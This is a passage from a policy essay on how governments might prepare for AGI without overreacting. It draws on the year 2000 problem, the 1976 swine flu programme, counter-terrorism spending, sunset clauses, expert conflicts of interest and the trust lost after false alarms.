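Quiggin would also give someone the official job of disagreeing, as the Catholic Church once did with its "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against proposed saints. This may achieve little. In the swine flu case, Alexander was easy to discount because he already had a reputation for caution. Quiggin doubts that such measures would have prevented overspending on the year 2000 problem, though they might have reduced it.

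### Programmes that outlive their reason

Unlike terrorism, the year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and within months of it governments closed programmes they had planned to run for years. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) puts domestic counter-terrorism spending at $72 billion in 2016. At $15 million per life saved, that spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to be worthwhile. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 2001. Even allowing for the institute's preference for smaller government and for deaths the spending may have prevented, the gap is very large.

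AGI is more like terrorism in this respect, because if it hasn't arrived by 2036, the people running the programme can say it is due by 2046. Legislators could therefore make the funding expire after a fixed period unless they vote to renew it based on new forecasts.

Expiry dates often fail because renewing a programme is easier than ending it. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress made 16 surveillance powers expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A fixed date could also do harm by ending a programme just when AGI was getting close, or by driving away researchers who want secure jobs. It would be safer to put expiry dates on large grants and keep a small testing institute permanently.

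### People who gain from alarm

Gartner helped to spread concern about the year 2000 computer problem and also sold advice on it. But Quiggin thinks fear of blame mattered more than lobbying. Managers risked a lawsuit if they waited for faults and something broke, but they risked almost nothing by repairing too much. Stuart Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project thought the effects would be small but kept this to himself because he needed his bosses' support to get the work done.

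Critics of AGI policy see a similar problem in the AI industry. A company that says its products may soon match human abilities, or even threaten people, also makes those products sound valuable. Ministers who believe such claims may neglect harms that AI already causes, such as helping fraudsters, or let the companies write the rules. The critics want governments to weigh evidence from the whole field and divide their efforts between present and future risks, instead of planning around what AI executives predict.

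That is good advice, but it isn't an argument against preparing. AGI could be near even if everyone selling it is exaggerating, and a policy that makes sense only if they are wrong is risky. Companies also have a reason to play down the danger when a regulator is considering strict rules.

Asking who would gain from each measure helps a government judge the warnings used to justify it. A subsidy for data centres helps the industry whether or not AGI is near, so the industry's warnings about AGI are poor evidence that the subsidy is needed. Compulsory outside testing and liability for the damage their systems do would cost the companies money. Incident reporting and defences against fraud also address present harms, so a government doesn't always have to choose between dealing with those harms and preparing for AGI.

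A government could keep anyone who stands to receive money for AGI preparation from deciding how large the danger is, but it is hard to find enough other people who understand the most advanced models. Many experts have worked for the companies that build them, and independent researchers may depend on grants that would shrink if donors stopped worrying. Making advisers disclose their interests helps, but it doesn't increase the number of experts without a financial stake.

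### Lost trust

A summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's report says the swine flu programme led to "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was probably small, though they admitted nobody had good information. The damage was clearer among officials, doctors and journalists, whom a government would rely on in the next emergency.

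A false alarm could cost more in lost trust than in wasted spending. The $10 billion programme from the discussion of waiting for a warning is worth about $2 trillion to Americans if AGI arrives. Suppose the government spends that $10 billion on a false alarm, and the chance that it acts on a later, real warning falls from 80% to 60%. If the chance of early AGI is 1%, the lost trust costs $4 billion on average. If the chance is 10%, it costs $40 billion, four times what the government wasted on the false alarm.

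One safeguard is to decide in stages. A government can do inexpensive groundwork without telling the public that a disaster is coming, and delay disruptive steps until the evidence is stronger. The risk is that the next stage may come too late, as the CDC's worry about air travel shows. Paul O'Neill, then the deputy budget director, had a more ordinary reason for deciding everything at once. The White House was busy, and he saw no point in making the president decide twice.

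Governments can also publish in advance what evidence would trigger each step, as astronomers did with their 1% threshold for asteroid warnings. People can then see why officials acted and why they stopped. But an event can meet the published criteria without warranting the response. Inside Story reports that two Canadian doctors blamed the fuss over swine flu in 2009 on the World Health Organization's rigid use of existing plans. They said the organization had stopped requiring that a pandemic virus be completely new and cause widespread, severe disease, and that a virus soon appeared that met only the new definition.

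A published trigger for AGI could also cause a false alarm if a model scored well on a test but wasn't dangerous. Officials would need the power to overrule the trigger, but each time they did, people would have less reason to trust it.

Announcing the odds would also help. If Ford had told Americans that most of his experts put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, a winter without one would not have surprised them. But fewer people might have come for the vaccine, so officials have a reason to leave the odds out.
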